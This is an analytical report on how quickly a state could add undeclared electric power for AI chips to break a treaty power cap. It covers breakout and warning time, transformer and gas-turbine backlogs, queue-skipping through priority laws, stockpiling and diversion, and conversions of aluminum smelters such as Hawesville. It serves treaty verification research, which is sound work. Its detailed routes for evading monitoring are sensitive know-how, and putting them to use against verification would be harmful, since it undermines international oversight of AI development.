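# How fast a state could add undeclared power capacity for AI

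## Power caps, undeclared capacity and breakout time

A power cap is a treaty limit on the electric power that a state's AI data centers may use. It would restrain AI because the specialized chips that train and run large models need electricity, and a site that trains the most advanced models can use as much as a power plant produces. A state that set out to break the cap secretly would need to add power capacity, and generators, substations and large transformers usually take months or years to arrive. A long delay would give other states a chance to notice and respond, but the cap would do little if the state could add capacity quickly.

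Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how long a state would need to add a given number of undeclared megawatts for AI. The research agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists AI "breakout times" among its open questions, along with whether dismantling data centers or chips would lengthen them. Any figure has to be inferred from delivery times for industrial equipment, construction times for known data centers, and studies of covert computing.

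### Why a treaty might limit power

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) argues that an outside party that can measure the energy reaching a data center with reasonable accuracy can roughly estimate the number of computing operations done there. The party might get the measurement from grid records, through espionage if necessary, or from its own devices on the grid. Economics researchers have done something somewhat similar, comparing China's reported growth with its energy use, and suspected that the growth was exaggerated. The paper concedes that measurements this coarse may catch only large violations.

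*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes a data center's load as high, continuous and flat, whereas consumption in most commercial buildings rises and falls over the day. But smelters, chip factories, paper mills and chemical plants also run flat, so a meter reading reveals a large user of power but not what the power is for. A data center with its own generators may not show up on the grid meter at all.

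Many specialists would rather count chips than cap power. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that chips are more closely tied to the activity a treaty would control, that few companies make them, and that secret data centers may be hard to find. They add that developers are getting better at distributed training, in which several data centers train one model. Distributed training also weakens a power cap, since a cheating state could spread its undeclared capacity over many modest sites. A cap is most useful as a second check when the chip count has failed, because a state that had hidden chips from inspectors would still need power to run them.

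### The proposals

No treaty in force limits AI computing, by power or by any other measure. The fullest draft is probably *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that regards superhuman AI as an extinction risk. The draft describes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would forbid large training runs, restrict some research and monitor every cluster of chips above a small size. Members would use data on electricity use only to help find chips. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) extends the monitoring rule to chip memory but not to power. Scher and colleagues say the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

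Plan A, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project released in July 2026, aims instead to slow AI down and keep it under joint supervision, with a long pause near the level of top human experts. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that the two governments would take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate nearly all existing ones and move them into data centers that each side can audit. In notes to an interview about the plan, Rodriguez and Cox report that countries in the scenario limit their growth by trading compute permits, and that its authors see a 5 to 20 percent chance of anything like it happening.

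None of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, which include Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* and *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, sets a limit in megawatts. Four set numerical limits, all in computing operations, operations per second or numbers of chips. A power cap in the strict sense is therefore hypothetical, though five of the eight list monitoring power consumption as a way to find hidden facilities. The time a state needs to power hidden chips still matters under any of these proposals, because a cheater would need electricity to run unregistered chips.

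### Breakout, sneak-out and warning

Undeclared capacity is power available to AI chips that a state has not reported under the treaty. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) likewise uses "declared" to mean reported by the state. Undeclared capacity can be at a known site as well as a secret one. If a state reports 200 MW for a data center that uses 300 MW, the other 100 MW is undeclared.

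Breakout time is the time from a decision to cheat until a given amount of undeclared capacity is running AI chips. The term comes from nuclear arms control, where it commonly means the time a country would need to produce enough fissile material for one bomb (Arms Control Association, *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program*). Building a usable weapon takes longer, a distinction people often miss (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation). The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed at a breakout time of at least one year, chiefly by limiting Iran to 6,104 installed centrifuges and 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium (Arms Control Association, *Appendix D*). Before the negotiations, Iran's breakout time was two to three months (Arms Control Association, 2021), and US intelligence judged in January 2019 that the deal had lengthened it to about a year. By December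 2020, after the United States had withdrawn, it had fallen to three or four months. Iran declared the agreement terminated on October 18, 2025 (*Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, encyclopedia entry).

Breakout time for AI, like its nuclear counterpart, measures what a state is able to do, not what it intends to do. It also ends before the final product exists, since powered chips are not yet a trained model, just as enriched uranium is not yet a bomb. Nuclear experts can use the amount of material needed for one weapon as a threshold, but AI has no agreed equivalent. An AI breakout time is therefore meaningful only if it specifies a number of megawatts, because adding ten megawatts is a very different project from adding a gigawatt.

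Assumptions about chips matter just as much. Scher and colleagues use "breakout time" for chips and concede that it might be too short under their draft, which lets existing chips survive. They think a violator might need a decade or more if states dismantled the chips and the factories that make them.

Warning time runs from the detection of a violation to the moment the violation yields the forbidden result, such as a finished training run. Suppose a state needs 12 months to get its chips running and 3 more to train the model, and an inspector finds the site in month 9. Warning time is then 12 + 3 − 9, or 6 months. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses a similar calculation in its economic model of a US–China pause. In the model, the delay before detection plus the delay in carrying out a response must be less than the time the cheating country needs to catch up with its rival. Subtracting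 the detection delay from both sides shows that warning time must exceed response time. Response time also includes deliberation. Gan cites a US assessment of verification under START, the US–Soviet treaty on strategic nuclear arms. The assessment distinguished collecting information from judging that the cheating mattered and from having countermeasures ready in time.

A state can try to finish before others stop it in two ways. In an open dash, it accepts that others will soon notice and tries to finish before they can act, so speed matters most. In a concealed build-up, it tries to avoid detection until it has finished, so it can build slowly. Nuclear analysts make the same distinction. Samore, writing on Iran, calls the fast route through declared enrichment plants "breakout" and the secret route "sneak out", though even his breakout includes an effort to delay detection. The Washington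 Institute adds mixed cases, in which a country does part of the work at a known plant and finishes it at a smaller hidden one. The AI counterpart of a mixed case would be a factory with a lawful power supply and an unreported hall of chips.

The Carnegie Endowment (2014) called the American focus on Iranian breakout at declared plants misplaced. It argued that inspectors watched those plants so well that a rational cheater would build elsewhere. Iran had failed to declare one enrichment plant until September 2009, when Western intelligence agencies were about to expose it. The argument applies only partly to AI. Centrifuges fit in a fairly small plant and need comparatively little electricity, whereas 100 MW of chips need a substation and a great deal of cooling. Secrecy should be harder at that scale, which makes open breakout a more serious option than it was for Iran. At a few megawatts,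 the Carnegie argument probably holds.

At least one published figure bears on how quickly a state could add capacity if it left a treaty and built openly. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) proposes that states give four months' notice before withdrawing, based on construction times. The fastest build of a frontier data center so far took about four months, and the fastest planned for a gigawatt-scale site is 12 months. Finke assumes that the country already has its chips and is just starting to build, and does not count any earlier wait for generators or transformers, so four months is closer to a minimum than to a typical breakout time. Construction dates also need some care, because the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* found that announcements did not always match satellite images at the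 two sites it checked, in the United Arab Emirates and in Memphis.

### From megawatts to chips

A data center's facility power is everything the site draws, including cooling and electrical losses. Its IT power is the part that reaches the computing equipment. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is facility power divided by IT power. At a PUE of 1.25, each watt of IT power requires another quarter of a watt for overhead.

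Nvidia's standard server with eight H100s draws up to 10.2 kW, or about 1.3 kW per chip, including each chip's share of the server's processors, memory and fans. At that rate, 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW of IT power. Koopmanschap and Barten use a rounder figure of 10 MW for 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 1 kW each, which is roughly a quarter less (an H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, whatever chip supplies it). The difference hardly matters for sorting facilities by order of magnitude, but in a treaty it would amount to tens of thousands of chips. Newer chips also do more computing per watt, so a fixed number of megawatts supports more H100-equivalents every year.

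Now take a site that draws 480 MW in all, and assume a PUE of 1.25. Its IT power is 480 ÷ 1.25 = 384 MW, and at 1.3 kW per chip that runs about 295,000 H100s, or roughly 300,000. The result is sensitive to the PUE, which an outsider would have to guess:

| Assumed PUE | IT power from 480 MW | H100s at 1.3 kW each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.1 | 436 MW | about 336,000 |
| 1.25 | 384 MW | about 295,000 |
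| 1.5 | 320 MW | about 246,000 |

So an inspector with a perfect reading of the grid meter could still misjudge the number of chips by tens of thousands. This makes it hard to choose between capping facility power and capping IT power. Outsiders can measure facility power, but a state could run more chips under a facility cap just by improving its cooling. IT power is closer to what the treaty is meant to limit, but inspectors have to go inside to check it.

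The loosest speed limit in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of existing proposals, 10^20 operations per second, would correspond to about 130 MW of H100s by the same conversion.

### The chain of steps

Whatever route a state takes, to run AI on undeclared power it needs generation, a high-voltage connection, transformers to lower the voltage to what the equipment can use, a building with cooling, and chips. Commercial developers already treat the electrical requirements as the deciding factor in a project. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* finds that how soon a site can get power matters more than energy prices or tax incentives, and estimates that a one-year delay costs an illustrative 100 MW data center in the United States over $500 million across its life.

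A state can start most of the five waits on the same day, so breakout time is the longest of the parallel waits plus the time for any steps that must follow. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that generators take 20 months to arrive, transformers 16, the building 10 and the chips 8, and that the high-voltage line is ready before any of them. If installation and testing take 3 months once everything is on site, the total is 20 + 3 = 23 months. Halving the construction time for the building saves nothing. Getting the generators four months sooner saves four months, but getting them sooner than that saves no more unless the transformers also arrive sooner. If a site already has power and transformers, the state waits only for the building and the chips, and finishes in 10 + 3 = 13 months.

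The last case also shows how much breakout time, which is counted from the decision to cheat, depends on what a state already owns at that point. It may have spare transformers in storage, or an industrial site with a much larger power connection than it uses, all acquired years earlier and legal under the treaty. Each such purchase removes a step from the process of adding capacity, so two states with identical factories and suppliers could have very different breakout times.

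## Transformer and turbine backlogs, and who can skip them

Electrical equipment is usually the last thing to arrive when a cheating state builds undeclared power capacity. An ordinary buyer in 2026 waits two years or more for a large transformer and about five for a heavy-duty gas turbine. Most of that time is spent waiting behind other customers, and a determined government can often go to the front of the queue, so the backlogs give a power cap a smaller margin of safety than they seem to. At the front of the queue, the wait is roughly one year for a transformer and at most about two for a turbine. A state that stockpiled both before signing the treaty would not have to wait.

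### What the equipment does and who makes it

A transformer changes the voltage of alternating current. Power plants generate at a fairly low voltage, so a generator step-up transformer raises it for transmission, and a substation transformer lowers it near the user. A data center that draws 100 MW from the high-voltage grid needs at least one large transformer, and its operator would probably want a spare.

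Large transformers are slow to make because engineers design each one for a particular project. The factory then tests and certifies it individually, which rules out mass production, according to CWIEME Berlin, a trade fair for the electrical manufacturing industry. The core requires grain-oriented steel, and the law firm Foley & Lardner says Cleveland-Cliffs is the only US producer. *Making the connection* (2025), a survey by the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie, lists copper winding wire as another bottleneck. Firms including Hitachi Energy, Siemens Energy, Prolec GE and HD Hyundai Electric are building or enlarging North American plants, according to POWER's *Transformers in 2026*.

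Switchgear is the set of circuit breakers, switches and protective devices that connects a site's equipment and cuts the current when something fails. It can be delivered sooner than a large transformer, but manufacturers have invested less in expanding its production. Wood Mackenzie counted over $2.6 billion of announced investment in wire, switchgear and circuit breakers, almost $1.7 billion of it for wire.

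A heavy-duty gas turbine burns gas to spin a generator, and the largest models produce several hundred megawatts each. The main suppliers are GE Vernova of the United States, Siemens Energy of Germany and Mitsubishi Power of Japan. The turbine blades have to survive extreme heat, and few foundries can cast them. Javier Cavada, head of Mitsubishi Power in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, said the bottleneck is the capacity of the whole supply chain rather than demand or capital (S&P Global, *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand*, 2026). Yearly demand has passed 100 GW, up from an average of 30 GW in the decade before COVID-19.

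The turbine backlog matters only to a state that needs new generation. A state that takes power from its existing grid doesn't need new turbines, but it still needs transformers and switchgear.

### How long buyers wait

Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market* reports that transformer lead times have more than doubled since 2021, and that lead times for large units ranged from 80 to 210 weeks in 2024. CWIEME Berlin cites an industry analyst who says large transformers took 7 to 14 months before the pandemic and now take over 24 months, with some orders taking 36 to 48. It also cites a 2025 International Energy Agency (IEA) finding that lead times had almost doubled since 2021.

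Lead times quoted in 2026 vary widely. The consultancy PwC estimated up to four years for high-capacity transformers, pv magazine (2026) reported. Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* gives over 12 months for most power transformers and over 24 for the largest. These figures are probably compatible, since PwC was describing the worst cases in a tight American market and Rystad was giving minimums. Wood Mackenzie's averages fall in between, but they are grouped by transformer type rather than voltage, so each covers units of very different sizes.

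The figures for the other equipment have less evidence behind them. Foley & Lardner's 2026 range for switchgear comes from one contractor's orders. The range for high-voltage breakers comes from Virtue Market Research's *Transmission & Substation Equipment Lead Times*, a vendor's publication that deserves less trust than the surveys.

| Equipment | Earlier lead time | Recent lead time |
| --- | --- | --- |
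| Power transformers | about 50 weeks in 2021 for transformers generally (Wood Mackenzie) | 128 weeks on average in mid-2025 (Wood Mackenzie) |
| Generator step-up transformers | no separate figure | 143 weeks on average in mid-2025 (Wood Mackenzie) |
| Switchgear | no comparable figure | 44 weeks on average in mid-2025 (Wood Mackenzie); 52 to 80 weeks for medium voltage in 2026 (Foley & Lardner) |
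| High-voltage circuit breakers | no comparable figure | 6 months to 5.5 years in 2024 (Virtue Market Research) |
| Heavy-duty gas turbines | 2 years just after the pandemic (S&P Global) | 5 years or more in 2026 (S&P Global) |

### Time in the queue and time in the factory

For a manufacturer with steady output, a new customer's wait is roughly

wait ≈ backlog ÷ yearly output.

By the same arithmetic, a shopper who joins a queue behind 60 people waits about three hours if the counter serves 20 an hour.

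GE Vernova (2026) had 116 GW of gas turbines on order or reserved at the end of June 2026, up from 100 GW three months earlier. It expected to reach an annual output of 20 GW in the third quarter, 24 GW in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030. The backlog would take 5.8 years to clear at 20 GW a year (116 ÷ 20), or 4.8 years at 24 GW a year.

A better estimate includes the planned increase in output. Suppose GE Vernova produces 20 GW a year through 2027, 24 GW a year in 2028 and 2029, and 30 GW a year from 2030. It then delivers 10 + 20 + 24 + 24 + 30 = 108 GW by the end of 2030 and the last 8 GW in early 2031, again after about 4.8 years. This matches the company's own schedule well. *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026) reported that the company was taking reservations for delivery in 2031.

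The queue has kept growing since. By November, GE Vernova expected to have at least 130 GW under contract at the end of 2026, according to the Russian trade report *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (ServerNews, 2026). On the same production schedule, that backlog would last until early 2032.

The formula probably overstates the wait somewhat. Some buyers will drop their reservations, and others do not want their turbines until later. The backlog also includes machines that are partly built, so the result covers time in the factory as well as time in line.

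Reservations explain why two statements about Siemens Energy's turbine backlog appear to conflict. *Data centers drive US gas turbine backlog* (Womack, 2026) quoted a sales executive who said in April that the company was filling orders for 2030–2031. But in *Siemens Energy lifts global gas turbine outlook on data center demand* (S&P Global, 2026), published in June, the head of investor relations said the company was "booked out" only until fiscal 2028, with slots for 2029 and 2030 filling quickly.

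The two dates are consistent if the later one counts reservations and the earlier one counts only firm orders. Firm orders came to about 60 GW at the end of March 2026. If filling them takes until fiscal 2028 ends in September 2028, output must be about 24 GW a year. The company expects orders and reservations together to reach 90 to 100 GW by the end of September 2026. At 24 GW a year, that is roughly four years of work, which runs into the second half of 2030. A new customer should therefore expect a turbine in late 2030 or 2031. A customer who holds a reservation or pays enough might get one in 2029, since Siemens Energy says buyers will pay extra for speed.

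Lead times from before the shortage, when queues were short, are a fair guide to how long transformers take to manufacture. The 2021 lead time was about 50 weeks, though some of that was probably queueing too. The present wait is 128 weeks, so about 78 weeks of it, or about three-fifths, is queueing.

Patrick Tarver, a transformer broker, gave POWER a similar figure. He said that there is no shortage and that a standard substation transformer of any voltage class can arrive 12 to 14 months after the customer approves the initial drawings. By his account, utilities wait longer because their qualification rules and vendor lists keep out alternative suppliers. Tarver makes money from such sales, and POWER found the claim hard to validate because utilities also have to meet technical standards and domestic-content rules. But a government in a hurry could waive most of those rules and accept a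 higher risk of failure, so his figure may be more realistic for a cheating state than for a utility.

Build time is harder to estimate for turbines. GE Vernova's results give output in gigawatts but not how long one machine takes to build. Mitsubishi Power's two-year lead time just after the pandemic is a reasonable upper limit, because it also included any queue at the time. At least three years of today's five-year lead time are therefore spent in the queue, or four if a turbine takes one year to build.

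### Getting to the front

Long backlogs would guarantee a long breakout time only if a cheating state had to wait at the back of the line. A state that skipped the line would delay each of the other customers only a little, because the quantities it needs are small by the industry's standards. At 20 GW a year, GE Vernova produces 500 MW of turbines in about nine days. A gigawatt of data centers would need around ten transformers if each handled 100 MW. Siemens Energy's new plant in Charlotte, North Carolina, is to make 57 large units a year at full capacity, so ten would take up about nine weeks of its production.

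Some governments already have the legal power to move orders up the queue. In the United States, Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to put certain orders ahead of others for national defense. The Department of Energy's *Priorities and Allocations Program* (2026), an internal order from August, explains that a supplier must honor a contract with a priority rating even if this delays earlier orders without one. Title I can also put domestic customers ahead of exports, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Trump's DPA Play*. An executive order in March 2026 extended this authority over energy contracts to the Department of Energy, and the White House's *Adjusting Certain Delegations Under the Defense Production Act* (2026) revised the arrangement in September. Congress has to renew the Act periodically, so a future government may have more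 or less power.

Title III of the same Act is slower. It lets the government pay for new production capacity through purchases, purchase commitments and other financial support. In April 2026 the White House's *Presidential Determination Pursuant to Section 303 of the Defense Production Act* called American capacity to produce large-scale grid equipment "dangerously limited" and authorized such spending on transformers, breakers, substations and core steel. It does not name gas turbines, but Akin's *New Defense Production Act Presidential Determinations Authorize Department of Energy Action* lists a companion determination on large-scale energy infrastructure that might cover them.

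Analysts quoted in S&P Global's *Impact of Trump's Defense Production Act move to boost energy supplies uncertain* (2026) doubted how much the April measures would achieve and expected legal challenges. The Federation of American Scientists could not tell where the money would come from. Both doubts are about expanding the industry, which takes years anyway. Eaton, for example, committed $340 million in February 2025 to convert an existing site in South Carolina into a transformer plant, and aims to start production in 2027. A cheating state that wants ten transformers needs only a priority rating for its order at an existing factory.

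A priority rating lets a state skip the queue, but the factory still needs time to build the equipment. Taking over equipment that is finished or nearly finished avoids both waits. A government could requisition a turbine on its way to a domestic power company, or reassign one that a state utility ordered years ago. Turbines are easier to reassign than transformers because they come in standard models, while a transformer designed for one substation may have the wrong voltages for another. A state that has not yet chosen its site can avoid this problem by choosing one that suits the transformer.

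Spares and second-hand equipment can also let a state skip the backlogs. Utilities keep spare transformers for failures, and retired power plants may still have usable step-up transformers and turbines. Outsiders can't easily estimate how many a given state could collect, but it would not need many to add a few hundred megawatts.

Stockpiling before the treaty takes effect is probably the most effective method. Even if the purchase took three years, it would be over before breakout time began. American utilities set an innocent precedent when they stockpiled pole-top transformers, the small units that serve homes, through 2022 and 2023. Wood Mackenzie's *4 years into a difficult transformers market in the US* found that this greatly reduced later demand and let manufacturers shorten their lead times. A state that stockpiled large units could truthfully say it was protecting its grid against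 storms or attack.

The main obstacle to stockpiling is knowing in advance what to buy. Custom transformers suit general reserves poorly, and turbines are expensive to buy and leave in a warehouse, especially since GE Vernova's average price per kilowatt is on course to rise almost 50 percent from 2025 to 2026. Neither problem would deter a government that expected to break the treaty or only wanted to keep that option open.

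### States that make the equipment and states that import it

A priority law binds only suppliers within a state's reach, so Washington could move its order to the front of the line at a plant in Virginia but would have to ask or pay for priority at one in South Korea. The United States is well placed for turbines and less so for transformers. GE Vernova builds turbines in South Carolina, although Energy Central's *GE Vernova expects to end 2025 with an 80-GW gas turbine backlog* reported that the company is splitting its new capacity between that plant and one in France. For transformers, the April determination cited "overreliance on imported equipment" as a problem. Even American-made units often depend on foreign parts, because manufacturers import finished cores from Mexico and Canada to avoid the tariff on the steel.

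China is the most important case and the least documented. It exports transformers to Europe, as do India and Turkey, according to Power Peak Digest, so it could redirect some of that production to domestic use. The published lead times are mainly for American and European buyers, which makes them a poor guide to how long a Chinese state company waits for a Chinese transformer. The wait may be no longer than the time the factory needs to build it, and the shortest figure for large units before the pandemic was seven months. Other treaty members would be unwise to count on the wait lasting more than a year.

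Gas turbines may hold China back more than transformers do. Cavada named China as the third-largest center of current turbine demand, after the United States and the Middle East, which suggests that it still buys from foreign manufacturers. But China can build other kinds of power plants, so a gas turbine shortage would limit it less than it would limit a Gulf state.

Importing states depend on their suppliers' consent, and a supplier's government could stop a delivery if it suspected a violation. But large importers can avoid the wait for new orders. Saudi Arabia has ordered more gas turbines than any country except the United States, Cavada said, and Siemens Energy is to supply 2.6 GW of turbines for two plants in Oman. A country with orders on that scale regularly receives new turbines and could divert one from its intended plant to a data center, having paid for its place in the queue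 long before under a lawful contract. A small importer with nothing on order would face the full wait.

The figures above support a rough estimate for each position. None of these times includes shipping, installation or testing.

| Position of the state | Large transformers | Heavy-duty gas turbines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Importer joining the back of the queue | about 2.5 years | about 5 years |
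| Maker that puts its own order first | about 1 year | up to 2 years |
| State that diverts units near delivery | weeks to months | weeks to months |
| State that stockpiled before signing | none | none |

Even the backlog in the first row may not last. Rystad Energy expects new factories opening in 2026 alone to add nearly 200 gigavolt-amperes of transformer production a year, roughly enough for 200 GW of load. Wood Mackenzie projected in 2025 that the American shortage of step-up transformers would shrink from over 700 units to 140 by 2030. Turbine queues are still lengthening, but a treaty could itself shorten them. Siemens Energy expects 110 to 120 GW of gas turbine installations a year worldwide, with 70 to 80 GW going to customers other than data centers. If data centers make up the rest, they are roughly a third of the market, and a strict power cap would remove much of their demand.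 Manufacturers would then have open production slots to sell, and companies that had canceled their data centers would own transformers and turbines with no declared use.

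## Converting smelters and other heavy industrial sites

An aluminum smelter already has a high-voltage connection of hundreds of megawatts, so a state that converts one can skip some of the slowest steps in adding power capacity. It still has to build almost everything between the substation and the chips. At Hawesville in Kentucky, the best-documented conversion so far, the developer plans to start running computers 19 to 23 months after buying the smelter. A government that did not have to wait for lenders or regulators could perhaps do it in a little over a year, if it already had the transformers.

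### How a smelter uses electricity

Smelters make aluminum by dissolving alumina (aluminum oxide refined from bauxite ore) in cells of molten salt and running an electric current through it to separate the metal from the oxygen. Gallucci's *US aluminum producers need cheap, clean power* describes the demand as hundreds of megawatts at a nearly constant rate. The supply has to be steady because the salt freezes if the power stays off for more than a few hours, and restarting frozen cells is slow and expensive, but short interruptions do little harm. The Australian government pays Alcoa, the largest American aluminum producer, to stop some of its cells for about an hour when the grid is short of power.

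Each cell, or pot, needs only four or five volts but a current that is typically more than 100,000 amperes. Operators therefore connect the pots in a series called a potline, so that the same current passes through all of them and the voltages add up. Alcoa's Intalco smelter in Washington state, which closed for good in 2023, had 720 pots in three potlines, according to Bell's *From smelters to servers*. At 4.5 volts per pot, a line of 240 would need about 1,080 volts. Grid power arrives as alternating current at a much higher voltage, so a smelter has transformers to lower the voltage and rectifiers to convert the power to direct current.

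A data center can reuse a smelter's transmission lines and high-voltage substation. It has no use for the pots and little for the rectifiers, which deliver one very large direct current, while a data center needs thousands of small, separately protected circuits. The transformers that feed the rectifiers have unusual output voltages, so most of them probably have to be removed too. At Hawesville, the dividing line is the point where the utility's five 161-kilovolt circuits meet the customer's equipment. The customer is responsible for everything beyond that point under the power contract, which TeraWulf (2026), the developer that bought the smelter, attached to an energy plan for the state.

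### From tonnes to megawatts

A smelter's production gives a good estimate of its power use:

average MW = tonnes a year × MWh per tonne ÷ 8,760,

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. A plant that makes 600,000 tonnes a year at 14 MWh per tonne uses 8.4 million MWh, or about 960 MW on average. Gallucci gives 600,000 tonnes as the expected output of each of two smelters that companies had proposed for the United States.

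Older plants use more electricity per tonne. Bell puts the figure at roughly 15 to 16 MWh for Hawesville and for New Madrid, a Missouri smelter that stopped in January 2024. For comparison, Alcoa (2025) announced a 240 MW power contract for its working smelter at Massena, New York, and RTTNews' *Alcoa secures 10 year renewable energy contract* gives the smelter's capacity as 130,000 tonnes a year. Together these figures imply 16.2 MWh per tonne, slightly above Bell's range, but the contract presumably leaves some headroom and also covers casting and other equipment.

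Applying the formula to a whole country gives an upper bound on the power that the state could take from its smelters. American smelters made 670,000 tonnes of aluminium in 2024 and had another 601,500 tonnes of idle capacity, according to Gallucci. China has limited its smelting capacity to about 45 million tonnes a year since 2017.

| Smelters | Tonnes a year | MWh per tonne | Average power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
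| United States, running | 670,000 | 15.5 | 1.2 GW |
| United States, idle | 601,500 | 15.5 | 1.1 GW |
| China, total capacity | 45 million | 14 | 72 GW |

The 72 GW used by China's smelters could in principle run more than 40 million H100s, far more than any state is likely to hide. Much less of that power is usable, because nearly all of China's smelting capacity is in use and its factories need the metal. Giving up even a tenth would cut output by 4.5 million tonnes a year, more than six times what the United States makes. Many Chinese smelters also have their own coal-fired plants, and some are in remote areas with poor fiber connections. But a cheating state would need far less than a tenth. One gigawatt is about 1.4 percent of the total, and two large smelters could free that much by running at half output.

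The true American total could be higher than this figure, because a site's grid connection can carry more power than its production suggests. Alcoa's other Massena smelter, Massena East, lost its last 84,000 tonnes of annual capacity in 2014, which at 15.5 MWh per tonne would have needed about 150 MW. Yet the site's existing facilities can draw up to 435 MW, according to 凤凰网's *美国制造业最大对手，出现了* (2026), a Chinese account of a Bloomberg report. A third potline that closed the year before explains some of the difference, and later upgrades may explain some of the rest. Inspectors who estimated the site's capacity from its final production figures would have missed more than half of it, so they should also record the rating of each connection.

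### From substation to servers

At a working smelter, the operator first has to tap the molten metal and shut the cells down in a controlled way. Then someone has to keep the substation live. At Hawesville, the local utility, Big Rivers, kept operating and maintaining about 482 MW of transmission capacity for nearly four years with no smelter to serve, according to a motion TeraWulf (2026) filed asking the state's regulator for a quicker decision.

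Clearing the site can be slow. Old smelters contain hazardous waste, and TeraWulf was still demolishing and cleaning up in August, six months after buying its site. Alcoa closed its plant at Badin, North Carolina, in 2010 and finished demolishing it in 2012, but Bell describes the land as still only partly cleaned up. To save time, a state could build on open ground beside the potlines or use the existing buildings. Bitcoin miners have worked inside part of Massena East since 2018, though their machines need much less cooling and protection than AI servers.

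The power then passes through large transformers that lower it from grid voltage to perhaps 13 to 35 kilovolts, switchgear that distributes it around the site, and smaller transformers that lower it to a few hundred volts at each hall. An ordinary buyer waits over two years for the large transformers. Commercial data centers also install batteries and backup generators, which a cheating state could leave out if it accepted that an outage would interrupt training.

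The halls and their cooling can go up while the transformers are on order. Hawesville's closed-loop cooling has to remove the heat from 370 MW of computing equipment, and the work needs 800 to 1,000 construction workers. Installing fiber is a smaller job that can be done at the same time. How long a conversion takes therefore depends on the transformers and the halls, and a state that had stockpiled transformers would be waiting mainly for the halls.

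### The Hawesville schedule

Century Aluminum stopped the Hawesville smelter in 2022 and blamed the rise in energy prices after Russia invaded Ukraine. It expected to restart the smelter within a year, according to Ritenbaugh's *Alcoa courts data center industry*, but never did. On February 2, 2026, it sold the site to TeraWulf, a former bitcoin miner that now builds data centers. The site's power connection was worth more to a data center company than to Century. Alcoa's chief financial officer said at a conference in December 2025 that the company looks for power at $30 to $40 per MWh, while data centers pay over $100, S&P Global reported.

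*Heavy industry competes with AI for grid access* (Plautz, 2026) reports that TeraWulf's site came with high-voltage lines, an energized substation and a connection to the regional network. *Loss of green smelter highlights Kentucky's need for clean electricity* (Gallucci, 2026) gives the existing grid capacity as 480 MW, and the later power contract allows up to 482 MW. A June presentation filed under Big Rivers' name (2026) allocates 370 MW of that to computing equipment, so facility power is 1.3 times IT power. At 1.3 kW of IT power per chip, the site could run about 285,000 H100s. The AI company Anthropic has a 20-year lease on the site.

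In the spring, TeraWulf planned to start drawing power in September 2027 and reach the full 482 MW by the end of that year. *What TeraWulf (WULF) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* (Griffin, 2026) reports that by November the company had begun driving piles for three buildings, up from two in the June plan, and expected to hand them over in stages from late 2027 to the second quarter of 2028. Full capacity seems to have slipped by several months, though the dates are not strictly comparable because the spring plan covered power and the November one covered finished halls.

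A government could have saved some of this time. Kentucky's regulator received the power contract on April 14. It approved the contract in late August, according to *State utility regulator approves contract for hyperscale data center in Hancock County* (Niemeyer, 2026). TeraWulf had warned that it probably couldn't finance the project on acceptable terms before approval, and that a delay could hold up full-scale construction. A state that needed neither a lender nor a regulator might have started full construction up to six months earlier and drawn its first power after 13 months. The real saving would probably be smaller, because approval was not the only thing holding the project back. In November, TeraWulf's engineering drawings were only about 90 percent complete, and its long-lead equipment a little over 80 percent.

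TeraWulf's other Kentucky project, Muskie, gives a rough idea of how much time Hawesville's old smelter connection saves. Muskie is in an industrial park without such a connection. TeraWulf announced it in May 2026 and expects the first 500 MW in the second half of 2028, 26 to 31 months later. Hawesville's first power should take 19 to 23 months, so the energized site saves between three months and a year. The comparison is rough because developers often start work well before they announce a project. Muskie's next 500 MW needs a new gas plant that the utility expects to deliver in 2031, though TeraWulf hopes to get part of the power in 2029. An old smelter connection wouldn't shorten that wait, because it provides wires, not generation.

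### Alcoa's sites and the bitcoin mines

Alcoa is trying to sell ten closed or idle American sites, mainly to data center developers, and hopes to raise $500 million to $1 billion over five years. Not all ten are like the Hawesville smelter. According to Bell, the site at Addy, Washington, made magnesium and silicon, Fort Meade in Florida made a chemical for smelters, Point Comfort in Texas refined alumina for most of its history, and Sherwin Copano, also in Texas, is a waste disposal area. Massena East, Wenatchee and Longview in Washington, Badin, and the plant at Alcoa, Tennessee, were aluminum smelters, but Badin has no plant left to convert.

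The sales have gone slowly. In February 2026 Alcoa's chief executive promised the first sale by the end of June. Bloomberg Law's *Alcoa Is Close to a Deal to Sell Smelter Site* (2026) reported in April that Alcoa was in advanced talks to sell Massena East to NYDIG, a bitcoin company already mining there. In July New York's governor imposed a moratorium on new data centers, which froze NYDIG's plan for a 635 MW campus, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *No Gas, All Hydro, Still Banned* (2026). In October Alcoa agreed to sell part of the site for up to $315 million to a data center company it did not name. Massena East seems to be the only one of the ten with a buyer. Most of the delay came from politics and bargaining, which would not hold up a government that wanted the site for itself.

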